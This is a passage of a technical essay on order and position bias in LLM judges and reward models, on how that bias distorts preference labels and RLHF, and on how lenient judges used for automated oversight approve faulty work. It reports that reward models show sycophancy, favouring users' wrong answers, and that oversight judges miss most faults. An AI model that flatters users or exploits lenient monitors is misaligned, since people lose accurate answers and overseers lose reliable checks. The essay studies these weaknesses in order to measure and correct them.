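Most judges favoured the first proof. GPT-4o favoured the second, as did Selene and RISE-Judge, two models trained specifically to judge answers. DeepSeek-Prover, which was trained to write Lean proofs, picked the first proof almost every time.

The last column is easy to misread. When a judge graded the proofs one at a time, it was right only if it gave the correct proof a strictly higher score, so a tie counted as a failure. A judge that gave every proof the same score would get 0%, and two of the models in the benchmark did get exactly that. DeepSeek-Prover's 13.7% therefore doesn't mean that it usually preferred wrong proofs. Grading separately does remove the influence of order, but it can replace an arbitrary winner with a tie. (Opus 4.5 may also have had an unusual advantage or disadvantage, because it had generated the errors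 or the misleading comments.)

Averaged over both orders, GPT-4o was right 49.6% of the time and DeepSeek-Prover 52.4%, so in this format neither could tell a correct proof from a wrong one. But only DeepSeek-Prover relied heavily on position, which suggests that being unable to judge the proofs is not enough to make a judge do so. DeepSeek-Prover was 85 points more likely to choose a proof in the first slot, while GPT-4o was only 8 points more likely to choose one in the second. GPT-4o picked the same proof in both orders 47% of the time, about what random choice would give.

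RISE-Judge chose the same proof in both orders on 72% of pairs, so something other than position must have guided those choices. More than half of them were wrong. RISE-Judge may have been swayed by an impressive appearance, because it was right in both orders on 96% of the Python pairs but on none of the pairs with a long, elaborate wrong proof. People asked about an imaginary Environmental Court also seem to have judged it by how it sounded.

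Swapping the order can't detect a preference for longer answers, because a proof is the same length in either position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues more generally that presenting a pair in both orders identifies a judge's position bias but can't separate a preference for some feature of the answers from their quality. A low flip rate on a hard subject may therefore mean only that the judge is relying on a different shortcut.

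### Why a constant push looks like a fallback

Labruna and colleagues found that the order of the answers mattered more when the models had less to go on, which looks like satisficing. But a model could produce the same pattern without changing its strategy. In Huang's formula for yes-or-no dilemmas, a bias of constant size changes more answers when the model has little preference. A constant bias towards the first position would likewise change more answers once the passage was removed.

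A push of this kind is easier to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. If $x$ is the strength of the evidence for an answer and $b$ is the push towards the first slot, the log-odds of choosing the answer is $x + b$ when it comes first and $x - b$ when it comes second. Half the difference is therefore the push:

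$$b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{p_+}{1-p_+} - \ln\frac{p_-}{1-p_-}\right)$$

The next table compares two made-up models. One has a constant push of 0.85. The other has no push when its choice depends on the answers' content, but as the evidence weakens, it more often picks the first slot regardless of content.

| Evidence $x$ | Constant push: chosen when first / second | Half the log-odds difference | How often the other model ignores the answers | Fallback: chosen when first / second | Half the log-odds difference |
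|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% / 96% | 0.85 | 0% | 98% / 98% | 0 |
| 2 | 95% / 76% | 0.85 | 10% | 89% / 79% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 86% / 54% | 0.85 | 30% | 81% / 51% | 0.71 |
| 0 | 70% / 30% | 0.85 | 80% | 90% / 10% | 2.20 |

A model may have a constant push toward one option position, or it may fall back on position when the evidence is weak. In both kinds of model, order changes more choices as the evidence weakens, so this pattern can't show which kind we have. Half the difference in log-odds between the two orders can, because as the evidence weakens it stays the same for a constant push and rises for a fallback.

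For Claude Opus 4.5, the log-odds of judging the proofs correctly are 1.73 when the correct proof comes first and 0.83 when it comes second. Half the difference, about 0.45, is the push toward the first proof. For DeepSeek-Prover, the log-odds are 2.92 and −2.22, which gives a push of about 2.57. With no evidence about which proof was correct, a push of 0.45 would make a judge choose the first one 61% of the time, and a push of 2.57 would make it do so 93% of the time. The gap between the two judges therefore reflects a difference in push as well as in mathematical ability.

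That doesn't show that Opus would have a stronger position bias on proofs beyond its ability. The two models were trained differently, and judges can differ this much on material that is not especially hard for any of them. Zhang and colleagues estimated a position term for each of three judges on the same set of summaries, where a negative term means the judge favoured the last slot. The terms were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But they used a single term per judge for all the summaries, which assumes that each judge's bias is constant, so the estimates can't test whether it is.

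The figure of 0.45 is also an average over proofs that Opus found easy and others it found hard. Suppose that Opus always took the first proof on 15.3% of the pairs and ignored order on the rest, where it was right 82% of the time. It would then be right 85.0% of the time with the correct proof first and 69.7% with it second, as in the benchmark. Two percentages for a whole set of questions will always fit both this account and one in which the bias affects every pair.

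### What averages can still rule out

Labruna and colleagues' data come closer to a real test because the same models answered in every condition. Half the log-odds difference can be computed from their accuracies, leaving out the unusable answers, which they appear to have scored as wrong:

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.55 | +0.66 | +1.82 |
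| Gemma 3 12B | +0.07 | +0.08 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +0.17 | +0.39 | +0.85 |
| Gemini 2 | +0.11 | −0.18 | −0.71 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.08 | −0.31 | +0.84 |

Gemini 1.5's push seems to grow fivefold, as it would with a fallback, but averaging over questions can produce the same rise. Suppose a model has a constant push of 0.85 and, with the passage, is certain and right on 88% of questions, certain and wrong on 7%, and undecided on 5%. It would be right 91.5% of the time when the correct answer came first and 89.5% when it came second, and half the log-odds difference would be only 0.12, because the push could affect the choice only on the undecided questions. So the rising figures for Llama and Gemini 1.5 don't rule out a constant push.

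The average lean of Gemma, Gemini 2 and Phi-4 changed direction between conditions, so none of these models can have had the same push in all three. A push towards the first slot can only raise an answer's chances when the answer moves there, so it can't produce an average lean towards the second slot, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. For Gemini 2, the direction changed when the passage was removed, but the instruction changed at the same point. For Gemma and Phi-4, it changed between the two conditions without a passage, which shared an instruction and differed only in the answers.

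These reversals don't fit a simple fallback either, since a model that falls back on the first slot should choose it more often as the evidence weakens. Phi-4 could have had both a bias towards the second slot and a fallback on the first that outweighed it once both answers were irrelevant. It is at least as plausible that the bias depends on the text of the answers, just as it depended on the article's position when Zarei and colleagues had models compare summaries.

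### What a better test needs

To separate the two accounts, researchers could test one model on the same questions, with the same answers and instruction, while weakening the evidence in small steps, for example by deleting more and more of the passage. They would ask each question many times in each order, or read the probabilities of the two labels, to compute the log-odds for each question as well as for the whole set. In some runs, the model could also answer "cannot tell". If it uses position only when it has no view, most of the choices that used to flip with the order should move to that option.

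Difficulty has to mean difficulty for the model, which human judgment predicts poorly. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, gave four models 451 questions from a biopsychology exam in all six orders of the three options. Llama 3 70B kept the same answer in every order on 94% of the questions it got right and 57% of those it got wrong, and the difference was larger for the three smaller models. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with how students had done on the exam.

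*AMEL* (2026) found the same problem with an author's own labels. It measured how earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's later judgments, and the shift was largest on items the author had labelled ambiguous. Yet on 79% of those items, the model had given the same answer every time before the messages were added. Sorting the items by how much the model's answers varied made the pattern clearer. The shift came from earlier messages rather than the order of options, so the larger effect on uncertain items isn't specific to option-order bias and should appear with any influence that biases the model's answers.

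Position bias is also hard to detect when questions are very easy. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, gave four models exam questions with the answer options in every possible order, and could detect position bias only where a model got roughly 60% to 95% of the questions right. Above that range, too few answers change for a bias to show, so Tamba interprets the absence of a signal as "not measurable, not unbiased". The same caution applies to the tiny differences that Labruna and colleagues found when models were given the passage, since four of the five models were right more than 90% of the time in both orders.

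*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) comes closest to the right analysis, with a statistical model built for multiple-choice benchmarks. It gives each language model a position bias that applies on all questions and a separate set of fallback preferences for the options. The weight of the fallback is a logistic function of how far a question's difficulty exceeds the language model's ability. The slope of that function, $\kappa$, measures how strongly reliance on the fallback rises with difficulty. If $\kappa$ is zero, the fallback has the same weight on easy and hard questions. But the method doesn't allow $\kappa$ to be negative, so it can't detect reliance that falls with difficulty. A fair test would compare how well the method predicts new answers with $\kappa$ free and with $\kappa$ fixed at zero.

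In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) asked 14 models which of two short stories describes an event that felt longer, such as an evening of chores or an evening spent watching a ceiling fan. The models had to choose one of the stories in the first run, but could also answer "same" or "cannot tell" in another. The table gives the order gap, which is how many points more often a model chose the story predicted to feel longer when that story came first than when it came second.

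| Model | Order gap, forced choice | Order gap with "same" and "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +50 | +38 |
| Llama 3 8B | +39 | +22 |
| Qwen3-8B | +18 | +17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +11 | +15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +5 | +13 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3 | 0 |

The gap shrank a lot for Llama 3 8B, as expected if the model had been choosing by position when it had no view. It hardly changed for Qwen3-8B, and it grew for Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-20b. Models seem to choose or avoid the "same" and "cannot tell" options out of habit. The gpt-oss models answered "same" in up to 85% of cases in some conditions. Qwen models declined to pick a story only about 10% of the time, mostly by answering "cannot tell", and Gemma models hardly ever declined. So a model that never answers "cannot tell" doesn't necessarily have a view. Bao and Srikumar didn't vary how hard the stories were to compare, and in their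 large dataset each pair appeared in only one order, so the effect of order can't be calculated for each question.

None of these studies combines all the parts, and a finding from October 2026 suggests that doing so will be harder than it sounds. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a machine-learning experiment with a version that contained a planted flaw, and which one they chose often depended on the order in which the two were shown. In the order where Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, as judged by another model. The subject was therefore not too hard for Claude, yet its position bias was among the most visible. *Tampered ML* tentatively suggests that reading the flawed version distorts how the model judges the original.

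The order of the options also changed the stated confidence of the Opus models and GPT-5.5, and how long they reasoned. If order can make a judge less certain, a correlation between low confidence and flipping doesn't show that the uncertainty came first. Showing that would require a measure of difficulty from outside the comparison, such as the amount of text withheld or how well the judge finds the flaw when it sees one experiment alone.

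## Reward models and the preference data they learn from

A developer who trains on a judge's verdicts also trains on its order bias, whatever causes it. The usual path from one comparison to a trained model has three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or an LLM judge picks the better one. That choice is the label.
2. The developer trains a reward model on many thousands of labels.
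3. The model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Most reward models learn their scores $r$ by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. If one answer wins 80% of the time, the gap between the two scores has to be $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

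Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO), but the labels matter just as much.

Some reward models score one answer at a time, so the order of the candidates can't bias them. Pairwise reward models compare two answers in one prompt, as an LLM judge does, so swapping the answers can change the reward. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, chose a pairwise model for ByteDance partly because single scores are hard to calibrate across different requests.

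A scoring model can still pick up order bias from its labels. If the labels favor first answers and those answers have something in common, such as a newer model's chatty style, the scoring model can learn to reward that trait. It can't learn to favor the first position itself, because its input doesn't include the order of the answers.

### Labels from models

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested replacing human labellers with a language model. Three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compared pairs of summaries, each in both orders. The largest picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%.

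An early remedy for option-order bias was to collect several labels for each pair of answers. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes a procedure that puts each answer in each position equally often and drops the pair if the final vote counts differ by less than two.

Answer order can also change how well an AI labeller appears to match human judgments. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI labels agreed with human ones 63.0% of the time when the answer people had chosen came first, and 69.3% when it came second. A developer who tested only one order would have measured agreement about three points below or above the average of the two.

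*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the weaknesses of AI labels, which are still in use. The survey also covers rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. These checks don't compare responses, so they have no order effect, but nobody can write one for a eulogy or for advice about a quarrel.

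When answers can't be verified, a common safeguard against order bias is to have the judge compare them in both orders. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes criteria for a request and another uses them to compare two answers. When they label pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), they keep only pairs where the same answer wins in both orders.

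### Labels from people

Human labellers seem to have less order bias, although the evidence is weaker than it appears. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 compare answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages, with ties allowed. They repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped. On average, more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same for both people and GPT-4.

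GPT-4's result suggests that many of these comparisons were easy, since Zheng and colleagues had found it consistent on only 65% of pairs of very similar answers. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that sometimes wrote gibberish in these languages. Each human verdict was also the majority of three people, which is steadier than one person's choice, though the three agreed only moderately (Fleiss's kappa of 0.54). If the same people saw both copies of a pair, some may have remembered their first answer.

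The labellers for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human preferences, favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. This could be recency bias, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Showing some pairs in the opposite order would have distinguished between the two explanations.

People also change their preferences in studies that don't test option order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with a margin of error of at least 11 points. A human flip rate of 30% in a test of option order could therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

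### What a first-slot habit does to the labels

Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 30% of pairs regardless of content, and decides the rest by content. That share is realistic given the flip rates Zarei and colleagues found under forced choice.

If system X has the better answer on a share $p$ of pairs, it wins $0.3 + 0.7p$ of them when its answer is always shown first and $0.7p$ when its answer is always shown second. It wins $0.15 + 0.7p$ when the order is random.

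| X is truly better on | X wins, always first | X wins, always second | X wins, random order | Score gap: true → learned from random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% | 0 → 0 |
| 60% | 72% | 42% | 57% | 0.41 → 0.28 |
| 80% | 86% | 56% | 71% | 1.39 → 0.90 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 66.5% | 81.5% | 2.94 → 1.48 |

If two equally good systems are always shown in the same order, the judge prefers the first one 65% of the time. A system that is better on 60% of pairs loses if it is always shown second. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce these errors.

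When the order of the options is randomized, a bias toward the first option doesn't change which response is expected to win, but it shrinks the lead. If 30% of labels go to the first option regardless of content, a true preference of 80% is recorded as 71%, which cuts the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry model learns by about 35%. The developer would then need about 2.6 times as many labels to distinguish this preference from a tie with the same confidence.

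The gap between scores shrinks by 30% for a true preference of 60% and by 50% for one of 95%, so developers can't restore both with a single adjustment to the drift penalty. Shrinking every score by 35% would do little harm, because it has the same effect as making the penalty about 1.5 times as heavy, which developers can correct. If the judge relies on the first slot more on some subjects, the reward model will also learn smaller gaps on those subjects, and reinforcement learning will then reward improvement there less.

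### What is lost with the inconsistent pairs

Asking in both orders and discarding the pairs that flip seems to solve the problem, because only verdicts based on content remain. But the judge probably relies on position more often when the answers are close, so the discarded pairs aren't a random sample. Suppose that half of 1,000 pairs are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
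|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs collected | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| X is truly better on | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Judge takes the first slot on | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| X wins, random order | 90.5% | 57.5% | 74% |
| Pairs left after discarding flips | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| X wins among the pairs left | 95% | 65% | 84% |

Discarding gives the right answer for each kind of pair, but it overstates X's overall lead because hard pairs fall from half of the data to 36%. Random order understates the lead. For a reward model, losing hard pairs may matter more than the error in the overall lead, since they are the comparisons it most needs to learn.

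Discarding labels when two runs disagree also makes a judge look more certain than it is. If a judge with no order bias would choose X on a particular pair 80% of the time, two independent runs will both favour X 64% of the time, both favour Y 4% of the time, and disagree the other 32%. X therefore wins in 94% of the remaining labels.

Filtering for order bias can discard much of the preference data. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the two answers in 1,000 pairs of creative writing whose preferred answer was already known. It gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. The researchers kept only the 500 pairs it judged correctly in both orders. It judged some of the discarded pairs wrongly in both orders, so order bias doesn't account for the whole loss.

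A gentler filter removes part of a judgment instead of the whole pair. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a judge compares two pieces of code on several criteria, and the method drops only the verdicts that change when the order of the two is swapped. Before filtering, answer A won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts and answer B 31.5%. After filtering, the overall verdicts leaned towards B by 0.9 points, while human verdicts leaned towards A by 1.6. However, the filter is still most likely to drop the criteria on which the two answers are close.

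### Reward models that compare two answers

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested five models that compare two responses, using several benchmarks. They ran each benchmark with the responses in their original order, with every pair swapped, and with pairs swapped at random. The table shows accuracy in the original and fully swapped orders on two instruction-following benchmarks. The last column shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the three settings, averaged over six benchmarks.

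| Reward model | PPE-IFEval, two orders | IFBench, two orders | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% / 75.8% | 30.2% / 74.2% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B, based on DeepSeek | 52.8% / 54.7% | 53.2% / 60.6% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B, based on Qwen | 54.8% / 50.4% | 53.8% / 54.1% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% / 67.2% | 66.4% / 64.4% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% / 71.0% | 65.3% / 66.9% | 1.3 points |

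On PPE-IFEval, swapping the order of the two answers changed RRM-7B's accuracy by 46.2 points, so the model must have picked a different winner on at least 46% of pairs. Its accuracy averaged over both orders was 52.7%, barely better than chance. A developer who tested it only in the favourable order would have thought it was a fairly good reward model.

A judge can have a strong order bias even if its accuracy barely changes when the answers are swapped. If the better answer is first in half the pairs, a bias towards the first answer raises accuracy on that half and lowers it on the other, and swapping every pair leaves the total about the same. RRM-7B's results suggest that the better answer was mostly in the same position on these two benchmarks, so Rubric-ARM's small accuracy differences there are good evidence that its order bias is weak.

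Xu, Liu and colleagues credit Rubric-ARM's stability under changes in answer order to the random ordering of answers in its training. They didn't train a version without random ordering, though, and Rubric-RM, an earlier model that also uses written criteria, was already fairly stable. The written criteria may account for much of Rubric-ARM's stability.

### Lists inside the user's message

A reward model scores one candidate answer at a time, but the user's message may contain a list of options. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test whether an option's position in the list affects the score. Five reward models each scored a reply for every option, and a model was counted as correct if it gave the right reply the highest score. The researchers then moved the right option to each position in the list.

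The reported standard deviation of reward models' accuracy across the four answer positions ranges from 2% to 28%. The highest figure is for DeBERTa, an older model from 2023. The results cover school mathematics and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Reward model | Lettered options, standard deviation: mathematics / MMLU | Options in a sentence, gap between first and last: mathematics / MMLU |
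|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 / 15.0 | 37.2 / 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 / 1.4 | 4.4 / 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 / 2.0 | 7.5 / 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 / 5.3 | 18.2 / 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 / 0.8 | 24.3 / 1.8 |

Label bias could explain some of the results with lettered options, where the reply includes the letter, but not the results in the last column. There, the question lists the options in an ordinary sentence and the reply is only the text of one option, yet the same reply gets a different score depending on whether the user mentions that option earlier or later. DeBERTa favoured the last option over the first, and the four newer models favoured the first over the last.

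The effect depends heavily on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time, had a gap of 24 points in mathematics and 2 points on MMLU.

A model trained on such scores could learn to recommend whatever the user lists first. Fein and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train a model to test it. A chatbot could acquire a primacy bias this way even if no labeller had preferred the first answer.

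They also tried to remove the bias inside the reward model. They averaged its internal activations for replies that named an option in one place, subtracted the average for other places, and removed the resulting direction from every activation. This cut DeBERTa's deviation in mathematics from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at 7.7 with lettered options. When the options were written in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's gap fell only from 24.3 to 19.1.

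The same approach failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and removing a single direction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. Sycophantic scores like these could help explain why one of Parikh's models agreed more with a stated preference after preference training.

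### The order of the scores in a rubric

A judge that grades one answer often uses a rubric that lists what deserves each score from 1 to 5. Choosing a score is then a multiple-choice question, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of the list matters. Six open-weight judges saw the list in ten orders, with every score in every position equally often. A judge that ignores position should pick each one 20% of the time.

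On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference between the two positions, choosing the last option 21% of the time and the first 20%.

The researchers used the scores to rank four answers to the same request, as a developer might when choosing the best for training. They compared a ranking averaged over the ten orders with one based on the usual order, from 1 to 5. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of requests. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed on 21%, 36% and 38% of requests in the three datasets.

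These results are compatible because a lean toward a position is an average over many comparisons. Reordering the rubric can raise one answer's score and lower another's, changing the winner even when each position is chosen equally often overall.

Ties may account for some of the changes. On a five-point scale, several of the four answers will often get the same whole-number score in the usual order, and averaging over ten orders produces fractions that separate them. Breaking a tie this way is a much less serious problem than replacing a clear winner. The comparison also doesn't show how often two particular orders would disagree.

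Judges that score several criteria at once are also sensitive to the order of the criteria. Moving a criterion significantly changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.8 of a point on the five-point scale. A scoring judge therefore avoids bias from the order of two candidates but can still have two other kinds of order bias.

More reasoning reduced the bias, but not consistently. On a set of stories, GPT-OSS-20B's bias statistic fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort.

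### Training a model to ignore order

The simplest remedy in training is to show a comparing model every pair in both orders. Xu, Zuo and colleagues put both versions in the same training batch and added a penalty for asymmetric judgments. Their model answers "yes" or "no" to whether one answer is better than the other. Let $p_1$ be its probability that answer X is better when X comes first, and $p_2$ the same probability when X comes second. The loss is

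$$\text{ordinary prediction error} + \zeta\,(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

averaged over the pairs. They set $\zeta$ to 0.1, so the penalty has a fairly small weight.

The reward is the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The model indicates that X is better by saying "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, so the average cancels a constant preference for the word "yes" or for the first slot. If the two answers are identical, the reward is exactly 0.5.

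After training, accuracy in the two orders was 68.3% and 68.4% on familiar kinds of requests, and 74.4% and 70.5% on unfamiliar ones. The order bias therefore seems small but still present. It is unclear how much the penalty helped beyond showing the model both orders, because there is no version trained without the penalty for comparison.

Jia and colleagues instead relied mainly on reinforcement learning. They first trained their reward model on the 500 pairs that Claude had judged correctly, showing each pair in both orders. Despite this balance, the model tended to pick the second answer, whereas Claude had tended to pick the first. They then rewarded the model for picking the answer known to be better, again using both orders, and the share of verdicts for the first answer gradually moved to about 50%.

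The share of verdicts favouring the first answer still varied from batch to batch, so they reweighted the correct verdicts. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first answer, a correct verdict for the first answer gets 0.8 times its usual weight and one for the second gets 1.2 times. This visibly reduced the variation.

A 50% share shows that the overall lean disappeared, but the verdicts may still depend on order, since flips in opposite directions cancel. This matters because the finished reward model was right on only 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in two sets of writing tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

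There is also reason to expect that rewarding correct verdicts will leave some bias on close pairs. As before, let $x$ be the strength of the evidence and $b$ the push towards the first slot, both in log-odds. When the data include both orders of each pair, average accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}[\sigma(x+b)+\sigma(x-b)]$.

| Evidence $x$ | Accuracy, no push | Accuracy, push of 1 | Accuracy, push of 2 | Asymmetry penalty $(p_1-p_2)^2$, push of 1 |
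|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 93% | 86% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 61% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |

Training should weaken the judge's bias on pairs where it has some evidence, because the bias makes it less accurate there. On ties, where it has no evidence, the judge is right half the time with or without the bias, so the reward does not discourage it. Training on clearer pairs may also reduce the bias on ties, but the reward does not guarantee this. The asymmetry penalty is largest on ties, so it is useful to add even at a small weight.

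Another solution is to give the judge a correct answer for ties. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a judge to predict what share of people would prefer each answer, rather than to name a winner. When people are evenly split, the correct prediction is 50% in either order. Without this training, Qwen 2.5 7B gave consistent verdicts on 50% of pairs when the answers were swapped, compared with 90% for the best trained version. The untrained model had no training as a judge of any kind, so ordinary training on winners might have achieved part of this improvement.

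## Automated oversight by judges that approve too much

In safety evaluations and automated grading, a judge often reads a single piece of work, such as a code change or the record of an agent's task, and approves or rejects it. The order of candidate answers can't bias the judge when there is only one, so the bias that matters most is a tendency to approve.

### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency with 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes. The same models then judged all the comments. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the test results and a corrected program, and had to analyse each comment before labelling it "valid" or "invalid".

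Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, almost 6,000 in all. They found 453 invalid ones, which gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

Suppose a judge with rates of 96% and 25% checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty:

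| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Faulty | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| All | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

Of the 939 approved outputs, 75 are faulty, so the fault rate falls only from 10% overall to 8% among those approved. A rejection isn't very informative either, since 36 of the 61 rejected outputs are valid. The judge classifies 889 outputs correctly, fewer than the 900 it would get right by approving everything. When faults are rare, high accuracy is almost no evidence that a judge can catch them.

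### Correcting the score without finding the faults

A developer who only wants to know how often a model's output is valid can correct for the judge's leniency. If a share $g$ of the outputs is valid, and the judge recognises a share $v^+$ of valid outputs and $v^-$ of faulty ones, it approves

$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

In the example, $P$ is 0.939. Solving for $g$ gives (0.939 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75) = 0.90, the true share.

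Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all fourteen models and all fourteen judges at once, using the human labels to constrain the judges' rates. Without any human labels, the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid comments was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

Because only one model was left to test each time, the reported maximum error of 1.2 is an average over the six ways of choosing that model. The task was also fairly easy, because five of the six models had shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each model's share as the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average.

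The correction also assumes that a judge catches the same share of faults in every model's work. If the judge in the example caught 35% of a new model's faults instead of 25%, the formula would give the share of valid outputs as 85% rather than 90%. An overseer also needs to know which of the approved outputs are the 75 faulty ones before letting the work through, and even a perfect estimate of $g$ doesn't identify them.

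### Agreement, missed faults or a lenient threshold

A judge could approve a faulty comment for at least three reasons. It could acquiesce, miss the fault, or detect the fault but rate it too minor to justify rejecting the comment.

Signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, separates the ability to see faults from the threshold for acting on them. Let $H$ be the share of faulty outputs that the judge rejects, $F$ the share of valid outputs that it rejects, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

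$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is 0 for a judge that can't tell faulty outputs from valid ones. The criterion $c$ is positive for a judge biased toward approval. These formulas assume that the evidence of a fault has the same variance for valid and faulty outputs.

A judge with rates of 96% and 25% has a $d'$ of 1.08 and a $c$ of 1.21, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has a $d'$ of 1.07 and a $c$ of 0.45. Measured by $d'$, Gemini was no better than the first judge at telling valid comments from invalid ones, and it only rejected comments more readily.

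A stricter threshold would help only partly. With the same sensitivity and a $c$ of 0, the judge in the example would catch 70 of the 100 faulty outputs, but it would also reject 266 of the 900 valid ones, and 4.4% of the approved work would still be faulty. The judge's actual threshold is about right if approving a faulty output is 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a valid one, and too lenient if it is worse than that, as it usually will be by a wide margin in a safety evaluation.

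An older study suggests a different reading, in which approval is a fallback. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, had judges mark trivia answers against a reference answer. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise says "correct" at a fixed rate. That rate was 69% for GPT-4 and 90% for Llama 3 70B, so they concluded that models tend to approve when in doubt. (JudgeLM, a model trained as a judge, approved only 19% of the time.)

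The same assumption fits the judge in the example equally well, if the judge knows the answer for 21% of outputs and approves 95% of the rest. Two percentages aren't enough to tell whether the judge approves when it doesn't know the answer or has a lenient threshold. They also weren't enough to tell a fallback on the first slot from a constant push towards it.

Acquiescence is even harder to assess from this experiment because the judges chose between two labels rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. The prompt listed "valid" before "invalid", and its worked example showed a comment labelled "valid". A bias towards the first option or towards the word "valid" could therefore have increased the number of approvals.

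To test for acquiescence, researchers could ask "Is it valid?" in one conversation and "Is it faulty?" in another, much as Braun reversed questions about legal clauses. Scores from 0 to 100 would then help to separate the other two explanations. For a faulty output that the judge approves, the answers should look like this:

| Explanation | "Is it valid?" | "Is it faulty?" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
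| Acquiescence | Yes | Yes | High, whether 100 means valid or faulty |
| Failure to see the fault | Yes | No | About the same as for valid work |
| Lenient threshold | Yes | No | Lower than for valid work, but above the pass mark |

A consistent judge's "yes" rates for a question and its opposite add up to 100%, so rates of 75% and 65% on faulty outputs would mean 40 points of excess agreement. Using lettered answers and presenting them in both orders would rule out a preference for a particular word or position, but some of the excess could still be verdict attachment.

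The scores matter because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident the judge is. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how prompts affect judges, points out that a judge that shifts from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one still counts as perfectly consistent.

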